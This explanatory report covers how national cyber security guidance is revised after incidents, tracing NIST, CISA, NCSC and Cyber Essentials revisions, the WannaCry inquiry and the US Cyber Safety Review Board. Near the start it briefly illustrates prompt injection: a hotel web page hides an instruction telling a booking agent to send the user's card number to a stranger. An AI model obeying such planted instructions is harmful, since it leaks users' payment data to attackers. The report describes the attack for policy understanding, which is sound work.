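# How national cyber security guidance is revised after incidents, and what that implies for AI agent guidance

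## What security guidance is and how a revision is made

National cyber security guidance is the official advice that governments publish on how to protect computer systems. It ranges from installing software updates to protecting the computers that run a waterworks. Most of it is voluntary, although a law, a contract or a government order can make any of it binding. A country's national technical authority, the government body that gives official technical advice on security, usually writes the guidance. In the United Kingdom this authority is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and in Australia it is the Australian Signals Directorate. In the United States several agencies share the work.

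The authorities revise their guidance because attackers find new methods, organisations buy new kinds of technology, and some advice turns out never to have worked. A revision may come within weeks of an attack or after twenty years.

One of the newest subjects they must cover is the AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction of each step. An agent asked to book a trip might search for hotels, fill in the forms and pay. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material an AI model reads, so that the model follows them. A hotel's web page could, for instance, contain a hidden instruction to send the user's card number to a stranger. Advice on agents is new, so most of the evidence on how it might develop comes from older fields.

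### The authorities

Britain's authority grew out of code-making. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has broken other countries' codes and protected British ones since the end of the First World War. CESG was its protective arm. In the Security Profession blog's *GCHQ, the National Technical Authority for Information Assurance* (2014), Chris Ensor, then a deputy director of CESG, described how its job had widened. When he joined in the late 1980s, CESG supplied equipment to protect the government's most sensitive secrets. By 2014 it also offered intelligence on attackers, guidance, standards and certification. Ensor compared it with NICE, the body that advises British doctors on which treatments work.

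Ensor also explained that CESG was an authority on its subject but did not police anyone. People would complain that CESG had forbidden something when it had only given advice, and the decision belonged to whoever owned the risk. An authority that only advises can revise its guidance without anyone acting differently.

The NCSC took over CESG's role in October 2016. In *New National Cyber Security Centre set to bring UK expertise together*, an announcement from March 2016, ministers had promised a single authoritative voice on information security. The centre, still part of GCHQ, combined CESG with the national computer emergency response team (CERT-UK), the Centre for Cyber Assessment and the cyber staff of the agency that protected national infrastructure. In *Making the UK the safest place to live and do business online*, its first chief executive, Ciaran Martin, explained why such a body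 should advise small firms. Too many unsophisticated attacks were getting through, and the NCSC could not respond to each one, but it could publish advice that made all of them harder.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes standards and guidelines. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), gives orders to civilian federal agencies and warnings to everyone. The White House budget office sets overall policy and can enforce it through its control of agency budgets. The National Security Agency looks after military and classified systems. By law, DHS must consult NIST so that its orders do not contradict NIST's guidelines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well that worked, and its findings appear below.

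### Four forms of guidance

Principles are the loosest form of guidance. They state briefly what good security should achieve and leave the method open. CESG and the Cabinet Office wrote 14 of them for cloud services, and that list has stayed stable while the advice beneath it has changed. Out-Law News (2014) reported that each organisation was to decide which principles mattered for its planned use of the cloud. The principles are generally voluntary, but companies that sell cloud services through the government's G-Cloud purchasing agreements must show that they comply.

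A baseline scheme is a short set of required controls that organisations can be certified against. The British example is Cyber Essentials, whose requirements the NCSC revises about once a year. It covers firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and security updates. Certification is voluntary for most firms. Since 2014, however, suppliers bidding for certain public contracts, such as those that involve citizens' personal information, have had to hold a certificate or prove equivalent controls. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2025), a note to public buyers, sets out these rules and advises against applying them in every case. For example, a sole trader who gives driving lessons to ten people does not need a certificate.

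Reference guides are much longer. They explain the risks and controls of a whole field and are revised in numbered editions. For example, NIST's Special Publication 800-82 covers operational technology (OT), meaning computers that monitor or run physical equipment. Its latest draft edition is the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026). A private company that runs a factory can choose whether to use the guide, but the government has expected federal agencies to comply with a NIST publication within a year of its release. When NIST revises a publication, the new one-year period covers only the new or changed material.

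The strictest form is the binding directive, an order that compels named organisations to take security measures by a date. Congress defined the federal version as "a compulsory direction to an agency" in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2014). In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires civilian agencies to quickly fix the software flaws that pose the most risk and lets them put off the rest. The directive does not directly bind contractors, but the law firm Wiley pointed out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that agencies must review their contracts with the companies that run systems for them. CISA also recommends the approach to all other organisations. Orders can bind private firms too, as they did American pipeline companies in 2021.

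A policy can make guidance mandatory without changing its text. For example, the UK government requires departments that handle its data to assess themselves against the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, a method for judging an organisation's resilience. The UK government's *Government Functional Standard GovS 007* (2021) contains both requirements, marked by "shall", and recommendations, marked by "should", so changing one word in a revision can create an obligation.

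### The steps of a revision

A revision begins when somebody decides that the current text is no longer good enough. An attack, an audit, new research or a change in a related document may prompt that decision. CISA's staff look for directive topics in technical assessments and in conversations with other agencies, then ask whether an order is the right tool. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) lists lessons learned, newer NIST documents to match, and changes in the threat as reasons for reopening SP 800-82. The decision to revise can be delayed for a very long time if no one presses for it. NIST published its security handbook for executives in 2006 and released the first draft revision in October 2026 (NIST, 2026).

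Next the authors collect evidence. In January 2026, NIST gave the public a month to suggest which kinds of OT the guide should cover, how to update its account of threats and incidents, and what to delete. NIST asked for a reason for each proposed deletion. Evidence about attacks arrives slowly when victims stay silent or investigators have not finished.

Drafting SP 800-82 then took about seven months, from the end of that first consultation in February to the draft of 21 September. A guide that has to agree with several others may have to wait for them, and this draft follows the structure of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Consultation between agencies also takes time, but skipping it can make the guidance worse. In GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), NIST officials said that DHS often contacted them only one or two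 weeks before issuing a directive, and then did not always use their technical comments. GAO warned that the directives might therefore omit important technical points.

For a NIST guide, public comment follows. Anyone can read the open drafts in NIST's *Drafts Open for Comment* and send comments. The SP 800-82 draft was open for 70 days, until 30 November 2026. Delays at this stage usually come from extra rounds of comment. In March 2023 NIST announced that it would revise its Secure Hash Standard, which specifies how to compute a short fingerprint of a file, "after considering multiple rounds of public comments". Those rounds led only to the decision to start the revision. Directives don't go through public comment. Other government bodies review the drafts in private, which is one reason a directive can appear much faster than a guide.

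The authority works through the comments, settles disagreements and obtains approval before the text is final. Approval alone can take years. DHS drafted its procedure for making directives in October 2017, and GAO found that it was still a draft in January 2020.

Users then have to adopt the new text, often after a deliberate delay that gives organisations time to buy equipment and retrain staff. Six days after CISA's June 2026 directive, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, announced that matching rules would become mandatory on 7 December, 180 days after the directive. The UK government accepts that old "legacy" systems cannot meet the requirements of Cyber Essentials and tells buyers to find other controls for them. Politics can also delay adoption. When federal agencies' record of fixing critical flaws within 30 days got worse, DHS officials blamed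 the 35-day government shutdown of 2018–19.

Assessment shows whether organisations have adopted the guidance. Cyber Essentials relies on a questionnaire that an outside body checks, and its stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests. CISA scans agencies' systems and sends them scorecards, but GAO found that DHS checked agencies' own reports for only some directives. Assessments can also fall behind schedule. DHS completed 61 of the 142 in-depth reviews of the government's most important systems planned for fiscal year 2018, and 73 of 142 the following year.

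The last step is withdrawal, usually by replacement. A 2019 directive replaced DHS's *Binding Operational Directive 15-01* (2015), and a June 2026 CISA directive revoked the 2019 one, according to ExecutiveGov. The British government withdrew *The Minimum Cyber Security Standard* (2018) and pointed readers to its successor. If an authority doesn't withdraw guidance until the replacement is ready, readers keep following the old advice, including any part the authority already knows is wrong.

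### Measuring the speed of a revision

Four measures describe how quickly guidance is revised and takes effect. Response lag is the time from public disclosure of an incident to the first official text issued in response. The revision interval is the time between successive final editions of the same document. The other two are the time from the draft to the final text, and the time from the final text to the date when users must comply with it. That date exists only if a contract, order or certification requires compliance.

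An invented case makes the differences plain. Suppose that a national authority publishes a guide to securing office printers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 March 2021 | The authority publishes the second edition |
| 10 January 2023 | A hospital discloses that attackers broke in through its printers |
| 24 January 2023 | The authority issues a two-page alert about printers |
| 10 January 2024 | The authority releases a draft third edition |
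| 10 September 2024 | The authority publishes the final third edition |
| 10 September 2025 | Government contracts start to require the third edition |

The response lag is 14 days and the revision interval is three and a half years. The draft took eight months to become final, and users had another 12 months before anyone enforced it. A supplier could have ignored the lesson for 32 months after the hospital's disclosure without any effect on its government contracts, even though the authority's response lag was short.

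### When an incident counts as the reason

In the invented case, the alert is clearly a response to the hospital's disclosure, but the third edition may not be. The authority may have started work on it in 2022, or may replace the guide every three or four years regardless of incidents. A new hacking tool may also have caused both the break-in and the revision, in which case the authority would have rewritten the guide even if the hospital had not been broken into.

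Because of this uncertainty, this report counts a link as documented only where the authority itself says that an incident or finding led to the change. No single incident has a documented link to CISA's June 2026 directive, because CISA explained the directive by a trend. It said that attackers often exploit known flaws and that AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and an attack.

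A revision that appears around the time of an incident may not have been caused by it. In October, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reported that attackers had hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. An industry group, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, cited those attacks when it asked CISA for a binding directive on OT. About two weeks earlier, NIST had published its draft of SP 800-82, with new material on water systems. The attacks may have influenced the draft, because water was not among the examples NIST gave in January of systems it might add. But NIST was already planning then to cover more kinds of OT, and it mentioned no incident when it announced the draft. If CISA does issue the directive, the coalition's paper will explain why the coalition wanted it, but only CISA can document its own reasons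 for issuing it.

The test will probably undercount the revisions that incidents prompted, because authorities sometimes keep quiet about an incident when the evidence is secret or the victim wants privacy. It can also overcount them, since an authority can cite a famous attack to justify a change it already wanted to make. A documented link therefore shows the authority's stated reason, but it does not prove that the text would have stayed the same without the incident.

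## How evidence from incidents reaches the authors of guidance

An authority can cite an incident as the reason for a revision only if it knows about it, usually because the victim chose or was required to report it. Evidence arrives by five main routes, and some is lost on each: the authority's own work with victims, legally required reports, investigations by the operators of security schemes, insurance claims and public inquiries.

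### Helping victims during an attack

The most detailed evidence comes from the authority's own staff, when they help a victim during an attack. Within hours, they may see the attackers' tools, the login records and the victim's mistakes. If they recognise the same method at several victims, they can publish an alert without naming any of them.

The NCSC can directly support only a few victims. In the year to August 2025 it received 1,727 tips about incidents, gave support in 429 cases and classed 204 of those as nationally significant. A ten-person firm that loses its payroll to a fraudster will rarely get this support, although Cyber Essentials is meant to protect firms of that kind.

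Much of what the staff learn also stays secret, partly because victims want privacy. Another reason is that an authority inside an intelligence agency, such as the NCSC, may have learned about a method by spying on the people who use it.

Authorities also collect voluntary reports from victims they never visit. In November 2026 CISA released a new form for these reports. According to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, victims use it to report whether the incident involved malware, hacking, an insider or the deception of staff. They describe what the attackers did using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. CISA expects the common vocabulary to help it connect attacks that would otherwise look unrelated. CISA can also protect the submitted information from public disclosure.

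### Legal duties to report

Since 2018, British operators of essential services, such as power networks and large hospitals, have had to tell their regulator within 72 hours about an incident that significantly disrupts the service. These rules do not require a power company to report a spy who spends a year in its network without disrupting the service.

According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend reporting to significant incidents that affect the security of systems without interrupting a service. The NCSC would receive each report alongside the regulator. Companies that run data centres or manage other firms' computers would also have to warn the customers an incident had probably harmed. In October the government proposed an amendment on learning how AI security incidents happen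 and left the details to later legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

The American equivalent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces it to concerns that followed two attacks. In the SolarWinds attack, disclosed in December 2020, Russian spies hid malicious code in updates to software that federal agencies used to manage their networks. In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States.

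The Act takes effect only through a detailed rule, which CISA has yet to finish. CISA proposed a version in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025. Many commenters wanted the rule to cover fewer organisations, cost them less and match other federal reporting rules more closely. A DHS shutdown delayed the rule further. The final text went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and Mascellino found it still listed as pending on 10 November. More than five and a half years after the Colonial attack, most American infrastructure companies can therefore still choose whether to report to CISA. Civilian federal agencies must report, and separate orders have required pipeline companies to do so since 2021.

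The European Union has moved faster with a narrower duty that covers makers of digital products. Its Cyber Resilience Act requires them to report severe incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, as Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026) describes.

| Rule | Who would report, or must | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
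| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Regulated services and their major technology suppliers | Basic notice in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | Not yet law; the Lords are due to consider Commons amendments on 7 December |
| US CIRCIA rule | Critical infrastructure organisations that the rule covers | 72 hours after reasonably believing an incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Not in force; White House review began on 1 October |
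| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | Early warning in 24 hours | Reporting duties in force since 11 September |

These deadlines suit an authority that wants to warn other targets, but they are much less suitable for someone writing a reference guide, because after 72 hours a victim may know that criminals have its files without knowing how they got in. The British bill allows for this by requiring organisations to report an incident's nature and consequences only where they know them. Unless somebody returns to the case months later, the official record may never include the cause.

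### Scheme operators and insurers

Some private schemes do investigate the cause of an incident. Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard require shops to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, a set of security controls. When thieves steal card numbers from a shop, the card companies can make it hire a forensic investigator from an approved list. The investigator records which of the standard's requirements the shop was not meeting at the time and whether each failure caused or contributed to the theft.

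An investigator's report on how a shop lost card data is close to ideal evidence for revising a baseline scheme. If shops keep losing data because they ignored a requirement, the problem is compliance, but if they lose data while meeting every requirement, the text needs to change. A scheme with an annual review, like Cyber Essentials, could act on such findings quickly. But the report goes to the card companies and the shop's bank, and outsiders see at most a summary. A shop that may face penalties also has good reason to dispute the report's contents.

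Insurance data, unlike the other channels, show how many customers did not have an incident. Insurers also know what each customer said about its security when it bought the policy, so they can compare the customers who claimed with those who didn't. (What such comparisons prove about Cyber Essentials is discussed later.) Their data leave out uninsured firms and losses too small to claim for. Insurers also may not learn exactly how an attacker got in, because they can establish what a breach cost and whether the policy covers it without knowing that.

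The insurance system can even prevent anyone from writing the cause down. For *Lessons Lost* (2023), Daniel Woods and colleagues interviewed 69 specialists in incident response, insurance and law, and found that insurers often appoint lawyers to direct the technical investigation. The lawyers commonly advise investigators not to produce a formal report or list the steps that would fix the problem, because a court might later order the victim to hand over such documents. This advice is sensible for a client who expects a lawsuit, but it means that an authority could obtain every document in the case and still not find out what went wrong.

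### A public inquiry: WannaCry and the health service

A public inquiry can demand answers and publish them. One of the best British examples concerns WannaCry, ransomware that scrambled files so that attackers could demand payment to restore them. On 12 May 2017 it spread through at least 100 countries by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March. In England it infected or disrupted about a third of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and ambulances, and infected 595 GP practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. On the evening of 12 May a security researcher stopped the outbreak by activating a "kill switch" in the code, which nobody in the health service had planned.

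The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, reported in October that the health service had received the right advice in advance. In 2014 the health department and the Cabinet Office had told trusts to plan their move away from Windows XP, which Microsoft was ceasing to support. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent alerts about the March fix before the attack. It had also inspected 88 trusts, none of which passed, but it had no power to make them improve. The department had a plan for responding to a cyber attack but had not tested it with local organisations, some of which reported WannaCry to the police.

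The NAO set out these facts but left recommendations to others. In February 2018 William Smart, the chief information officer for health and social care, made 22 recommendations in a review of the attack, including that trusts work towards Cyber Essentials Plus, the stricter version of the scheme, by June 2021. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then pressed the department for a costed plan. The department later put the cost of the attack at £92 million, a figure it had been unable to give the NAO.

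In April 2018 the NHS also replaced its security questionnaire with the Data Security and Protection Toolkit, an annual self-assessment against ten standards. The content of the standards has no documented link to WannaCry. Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, had proposed them and a redesigned questionnaire in July 2016, ten months before the attack, and the government accepted the standards two months after it. The June 2021 target does have a documented link to WannaCry, because Smart set it in a review of the attack.

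An inquiry into WannaCry could add little to the technical advice, which already told trusts to install updates and replace unsupported software. It publicly explained why they hadn't, which gave officials grounds for deadlines, funding and stricter checks. The timetable was still slow. NHS bodies had until four years after the attack to reach the standard Smart had named, and in September 2024 the NHS began assessing its larger organisations against the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework instead.

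The NAO's inquiry was a single investigation by an auditor that covers many other subjects. The public service it examined had to answer its questions, which few private companies have to do.

### The US Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States set up a permanent body to do this work, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and its first members took their seats in February 2022. Herr (2024) told a Senate committee that the Board was a product of the SolarWinds attack. Biden ordered it to review that attack first, but DHS gave it a different first case and it never reviewed SolarWinds.

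The Board had 15 members from government and industry, and DHS supplied its chair. Hanson (2026) reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign it an incident. It could not compel anyone to give evidence. It sent its recommendations to the secretary through CISA's director, and companies had no legal duty to follow them.

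The Board completed three reviews. The first, in 2022, covered a flaw in Log4j, a free event-recording component built into a vast number of programs. The second covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers who got into large companies by simple means. The Board recommended login methods that a fake website can't defeat. In the third review, published in April 2024, it blamed avoidable errors by Microsoft for a Chinese intrusion into US officials' email. Microsoft's chief executive responded by ordering staff to put security first.

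Jeff Greene, who led the White House team that drafted the order and later sat on the Board, criticizes parts of his own design in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025). He argues that the Board should investigate incidents rather than hacking groups or general issues. He thinks the Lapsus$ review did not meet this standard, because industry already knew the group well and the government had no special insight to add.

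DHS dismissed all the Board's members in January 2025, days into the second Trump administration, saying it was cutting costs. The Board was in the early stages of reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. One dismissed member told Axios that the Board had needed a few years to settle how it would investigate (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). A former member, Katie Moussouris, expected any successors to start from scratch.

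The order that created the Board remains in force, but all the seats were still empty in late November 2026. That month, failures hit Microsoft's email service, the air traffic control network and a classified network at the National Security Agency. Officials did not blame hackers for any of them. Senator Mark Warner suspected that the cause was organisations rushing to fix flaws that AI had exposed. If he is right, the people who write guidance need to know, because CISA's June directive requires agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws faster.

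The published explanations do not settle the matter. Microsoft traced its failure to a defect it introduced in July, made worse by heavy traffic and by equipment already out of service. The air traffic failure appeared during work on a router, and the security agency cited routine maintenance. Each organisation explained its own failure, and no federal agency has published a joint study of the three. The old Board might not have published one either, since it never reviewed an accidental outage.

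Two bills would create a successor. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House on 17 November, would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Senator Ed Markey's September bill proposes an independent board that could compel evidence. Both were in committee in late November and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by 3 January.

Australia has gone further. In May 2026 it appointed the members of a Cyber Incident Review Board that Parliament had established in 2024. The board can compel information from organisations that decline to help, according to The Record's *Australia launches cyber review board modeled on version disbanded in US*. A company that has been attacked, the minister, the national cyber security coordinator or any board member can ask for a review, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *The Cyber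 Incident Review Board*. The European Union has given a similar task to its cyber security agency, which had not yet carried out a review when Australia appointed its board.

### The aviation model and the objections to it

Supporters of these boards usually have air crash investigations in mind. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American crashes separately from the Federal Aviation Administration, which writes the safety rules. It can compel evidence, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. When the NTSB makes a safety recommendation to the transport department, the transport secretary must respond within 90 days. This duty matters for guidance because it makes the government say publicly whether it will act on a finding.

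In computer security, the people who know most about an incident have reasons to say little. Herr told the senators that firms hired to clean up after an attack have to think about their standing with clients, while the victims have reputations to protect. An outside investigator has neither problem, and can also compare several victims and discover a weakness that each thought only it had.

Greene himself notes that the comparison has limits. A crash is over when the investigators arrive, but an intrusion may continue for months, and a review that starts too early takes up the time of the people trying to end it. Attackers also read published reports, a problem that investigators of engine failures don't have. Australia addresses both problems by waiting until the response is over and leaving classified information out of what it publishes. As a result, its reports come later and may lack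 the most useful detail.

During the response to Salt Typhoon, victim companies worried that CISA would share with the Board what they told its responders. Greene, who was then at CISA, spent weeks assuring them that it would not. He calls the close tie between the two bodies perhaps the biggest mistake in the design. An investigator can thus reduce the evidence that victims give an authority, at least if the two look like one organisation. The ROOT CAUSE Act would put its new board inside CISA, which risks repeating the mistake.

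Members' outside interests are harder to deal with, because the people who understand large computer systems mostly work for the companies that build them. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* names a Google vice-president as deputy chair and a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike as a member. Both companies compete with Microsoft. Members often had to withdraw from cases because of such interests, and Greene wants temporary voting members to take their places. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked DHS in 2025 to review the Board's structure before appointing new members, because the Board had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest.

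Review boards also differ on whether to assign blame. Australia's board is not allowed to, on the theory that people speak more freely when they won't be punished. But the American review with the clearest effect was the one in which the Board blamed a named company. Explaining an incident and assigning blame may need different bodies, as in aviation, where the NTSB explains a crash and other agencies and the courts decide who is liable.

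DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) urged Congress to write the Board into law so that it could withstand political pressure. Congress had not done so by January 2025, when DHS was able to remove all the Board's members.

### What the evidence leaves out

Investigations start from incidents that somebody noticed. The SolarWinds attackers began sending out their altered updates around March 2020, and no government agency raised the alarm. FireEye, a private security company, found the operation in December, after the same attackers had broken into its own network. Ransomware attackers, by contrast, reveal themselves when they demand money. An authority that counted reported incidents would therefore see a great deal of ransomware and very little spying, whatever the true proportions.

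Disclosure filters the cases again, because companies hide what embarrasses them and differ in how much the law makes them reveal. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes the same problem in AI, where the public heard of recent incidents only through researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved.

Many of the cases that come to light have no known cause. Some victims kept no records of network activity. In other cases the attackers deleted the records, or the company rebuilt its computers before anyone had copied their contents. Investigators with more power may also fail to find the cause. The Cyber Safety Review Board had Microsoft's cooperation but could not establish how the Chinese attackers had obtained the digital key that let them into the email accounts.

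Counting causes can mislead even when the causes are known. Suppose that 60 of 100 breached firms did not use a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. That is strong evidence that the step helps if only 20% of all firms do without one, but no evidence if 60% do. Anyone writing a baseline scheme needs both rates, and incident reports don't contain the one for all firms.

Hardly anyone in computer security records near misses, events that could foreseeably have caused an incident but did not. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of them from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. Computer security has no equivalent on that scale, so a near miss becomes known if the person who discovers it happens to publish it.

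One of the most serious incidents came to light in March 2024, when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a hidden back door in XZ Utils, a free compression tool. The code had already reached test versions of several Linux operating systems and might soon have spread to servers around the world. No law required Freund to report it, but he posted his findings on a public mailing list.

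## Cyber Essentials: a certified baseline revised every year

Cyber Essentials gives British officials evidence beyond incident reports, because its assessors also inspect organisations that have had no incident. The NCSC owns the scheme, and the company IASME has run it on the NCSC's behalf since 2020 and licenses the assessment firms. The two organisations review the requirements every year but don't always issue a new edition, and none took effect in 2024.

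### Five controls chosen from real attacks

The scheme began when industry asked GCHQ which security controls really mattered. CESG had been investigating attacks on several large organisations. In the NCSC's brochure *Cyber Essentials* (2025), Chris Ensor, by then a deputy director of the NCSC, recalled the finding that the attackers were capable but their techniques were "far from cutting edge", and that one or more of five controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing.

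CESG checked those controls against a threat model that covered attacks over the internet with publicly known tools. Industry groups suggested many more controls, and CESG asked whether each would make a tangible difference against such attacks. It also considered that every addition would make a certificate harder and more expensive to get. It kept the original five. Meanwhile, a public call for evidence had found that no existing standard met the government's needs. The government launched the scheme on 5 June 2014, according to the advice website Get Safe Online (2014).

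The choice of controls therefore has a documented link to real attacks, though the published accounts don't identify the attacks and differ on who was involved. In 2014 the UK government wrote that CESG had analysed successful attacks on a wide range of organisations to find the controls that best stop unsophisticated attackers, whereas Ensor remembered large organisations and capable attackers. This matters because about 70% of the organisations with a basic certificate are now small or very small, and lessons from large ones may not fit them. The government also claimed only that the controls would have stopped most of the basic attacks "of which Government has detailed knowledge", so attacks that nobody reported or noticed had no influence on the list.

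The headings have hardly changed since. Firewalls block unwanted connections from the internet. Secure configuration means removing unneeded accounts and software and changing default passwords. User access control gives people only the accounts and permissions their jobs require, so that malware on a clerk's laptop can't take over the whole network. Malware protection stops malicious programs from running. Security update management, which the 2014 text called patch management, fixes known flaws before attackers can use them.

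Ensor also explained why there are two levels. The security assessments then on the market could be prohibitively expensive, while a checked questionnaire could have a fixed price. Some customers needed more confidence than a questionnaire gave, so CESG added Cyber Essentials Plus. Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials* reported that in 2025 the basic certificate cost £320 to £600 and the Plus version about £2,000 or more. The government compared certification to the MoT, the yearly roadworthiness test for British cars, which shows only that a car was sound on the day of the test. Organisations must recertify every 12 months.

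The 2014 requirements were loose by later standards. Firms had to install security patches "in a timely manner", with 14 days as an example, and 30 days was the example for other updates. A firm with a sound business reason for not applying a control could use an alternative. The text did not mention multi-factor authentication (MFA), which adds a second login step, and it had no rules for cloud services. Administrators had to change their passwords regularly, for example every 60 days, a practice the NCSC now advises against.

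### The overhaul of January 2022

The NCSC made several smaller revisions before it rewrote the requirements. Anne W, who heads the NCSC's work on industry assurance, dates the first major update to 2016 in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* and attributes it to emerging threats and feedback from early adopters. BISS Ltd's *Updated Cyber Essentials Requirements From March 1st 2017* reports that requirements taking effect that month extended the scheme to servers rented from a cloud company. An update in April 2021 made no major changes, according to IASME's *Changes to Cyber Essentials requirements* (2021).

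Version 3.0 took effect on 24 January 2022. The NCSC's *Update to the Cyber Essentials technical controls* (2021) called it the biggest overhaul since the scheme's launch and attributed it mainly to the adoption of cloud services and the move to home working during the COVID-19 pandemic. The NCSC based many of the changes on feedback from assessors and applicants and on talks with the Cloud Industry Forum, a trade body. A press release on 24 January, which appears in techUK's *New look Cyber Essentials scheme supports organisations to stay ahead* (2022), added the growing risk of ransomware as a reason.

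Until then the scheme had covered rented servers but left out services such as online email, where a firm manages little more than its own accounts. IASME's *The January changes to the Cyber Essentials scheme* (2021) explained that people commonly and wrongly assume cloud services are secure from the start. Under the new rule, the customer is responsible for ensuring that all five controls are in place, even where the provider does the work. With online email, for example, the provider installs the updates, and the customer must seek evidence of that. The customer also decides who has an account and removes unneeded accounts.

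The same revision made MFA compulsory for cloud services. IASME cited a rising number of attacks in which criminals stole passwords to cloud accounts. The rule applied to administrators at once and gave firms a year to extend it to all other users. The NCSC later moved that deadline from January to April 2023, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Set for April 2023 Update* (2022) reported.

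Home working raised a more practical difficulty, because a firm can manage the laptop it gives an employee but can hardly manage the employee's home router. Version 3.0 took home routers out of the assessment unless the employer had supplied them, and required firms to protect the laptop or phone with a software firewall. If a home worker connects through the company's private network, the company's firewall meets this requirement. Devices that employees own and use for work stayed within the scheme.

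The revision also requires every certificate to cover the devices people work on. Some organisations had certified only their servers and left out the computers administrators used to control them, so an attacker who took over an administrator's laptop could have reached a certified server.

Only one change in 2022 has a documented link to a named incident. Previously, firms had to apply a security fix quickly only if the flaw met a list of criteria. Version 3.0 dropped the list and gave firms 14 days to install every update that fixes a flaw rated critical or high risk by the software's maker, or scored at least 7 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard severity scale. The 14-day limit also applied to updates whose maker gave no details of severity.

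IASME illustrated the reason with the early 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. It said that within seven days, a complex attack by state hackers had become a commodity attack, one that ordinary criminals could carry out. Ransomware followed 12 hours later. IASME concluded that firms could no longer be selective about which serious flaws to fix, because a difficult attack can become an easy one within hours.

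IASME used the attacks as an illustration, which is weaker evidence of cause than a plain statement that they led to the rule. The NCSC's own announcement mentioned no incident, but it referred readers to IASME for the reasoning, so this report treats the link as documented. IASME published its explanation about nine months after Microsoft disclosed the flaws in March 2021.

The Exchange case is also better evidence for dropping the criteria than for a 14-day limit. A firm that took the full 14 days could have spent a week exposed to an attack that any criminal could buy or copy. The NCSC accepts that the limit is a compromise. It considers a longer period a serious risk and says a shorter one may not be practical, and it repeated that reasoning unchanged in 2025 and 2026. The compromise will become harder to defend if, as CISA fears, AI speeds up attacks on newly fixed flaws.

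Ransomware was one of the stated reasons for the overhaul. Backups let a victim restore its files without paying, but version 3.0 only recommended them. This is consistent with the 2014 text, which covered controls that stop attackers from getting in and expressly left out detection and recovery. Making backups a sixth control would also raise the cost for every applicant. In 2026 the NCSC moved its advice on backups towards the front of the document but still did not make them a requirement.

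### Clarifications in 2023 and 2025

Version 3.1 took effect on 24 April 2023. All of its changes came from feedback from assessors and applicants, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials technical requirements updated for April 2023* (2023), and several made the rules easier to meet. Applicants no longer had to list the model of every laptop and phone. The previous edition had also required them to keep all firmware (the software built into a device) up to date, but they complained that information about firmware was hard to find, so the NCSC narrowed the rule to firewalls and routers.

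Another change corrected a requirement that some firms could not meet, which was to lock a device after no more than ten wrong guesses at its password or PIN. IASME's *What are the changes to Cyber Essentials this year* (2023) gives the example of Samsung phones, which allowed at least 15 guesses and had no setting to lower the number. Applicants may now use the manufacturer's default where it can't be changed.

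The NCSC also rewrote the section on malware after people questioned how well some of its methods worked. It removed sandboxing, which means running a suspect program in isolation, from the list of acceptable methods and stopped requiring antivirus software that recognises malicious files by their known signatures. IASME attributed these changes to new research and advice from vendors.

IASME mentioned incidents only when explaining a new passage on asset management, which means keeping an accurate record of equipment and software. It said many major incidents happen because an organisation doesn't know that an old device is still connected to its network, but it named no example. The NCSC recommends asset management but does not require it.

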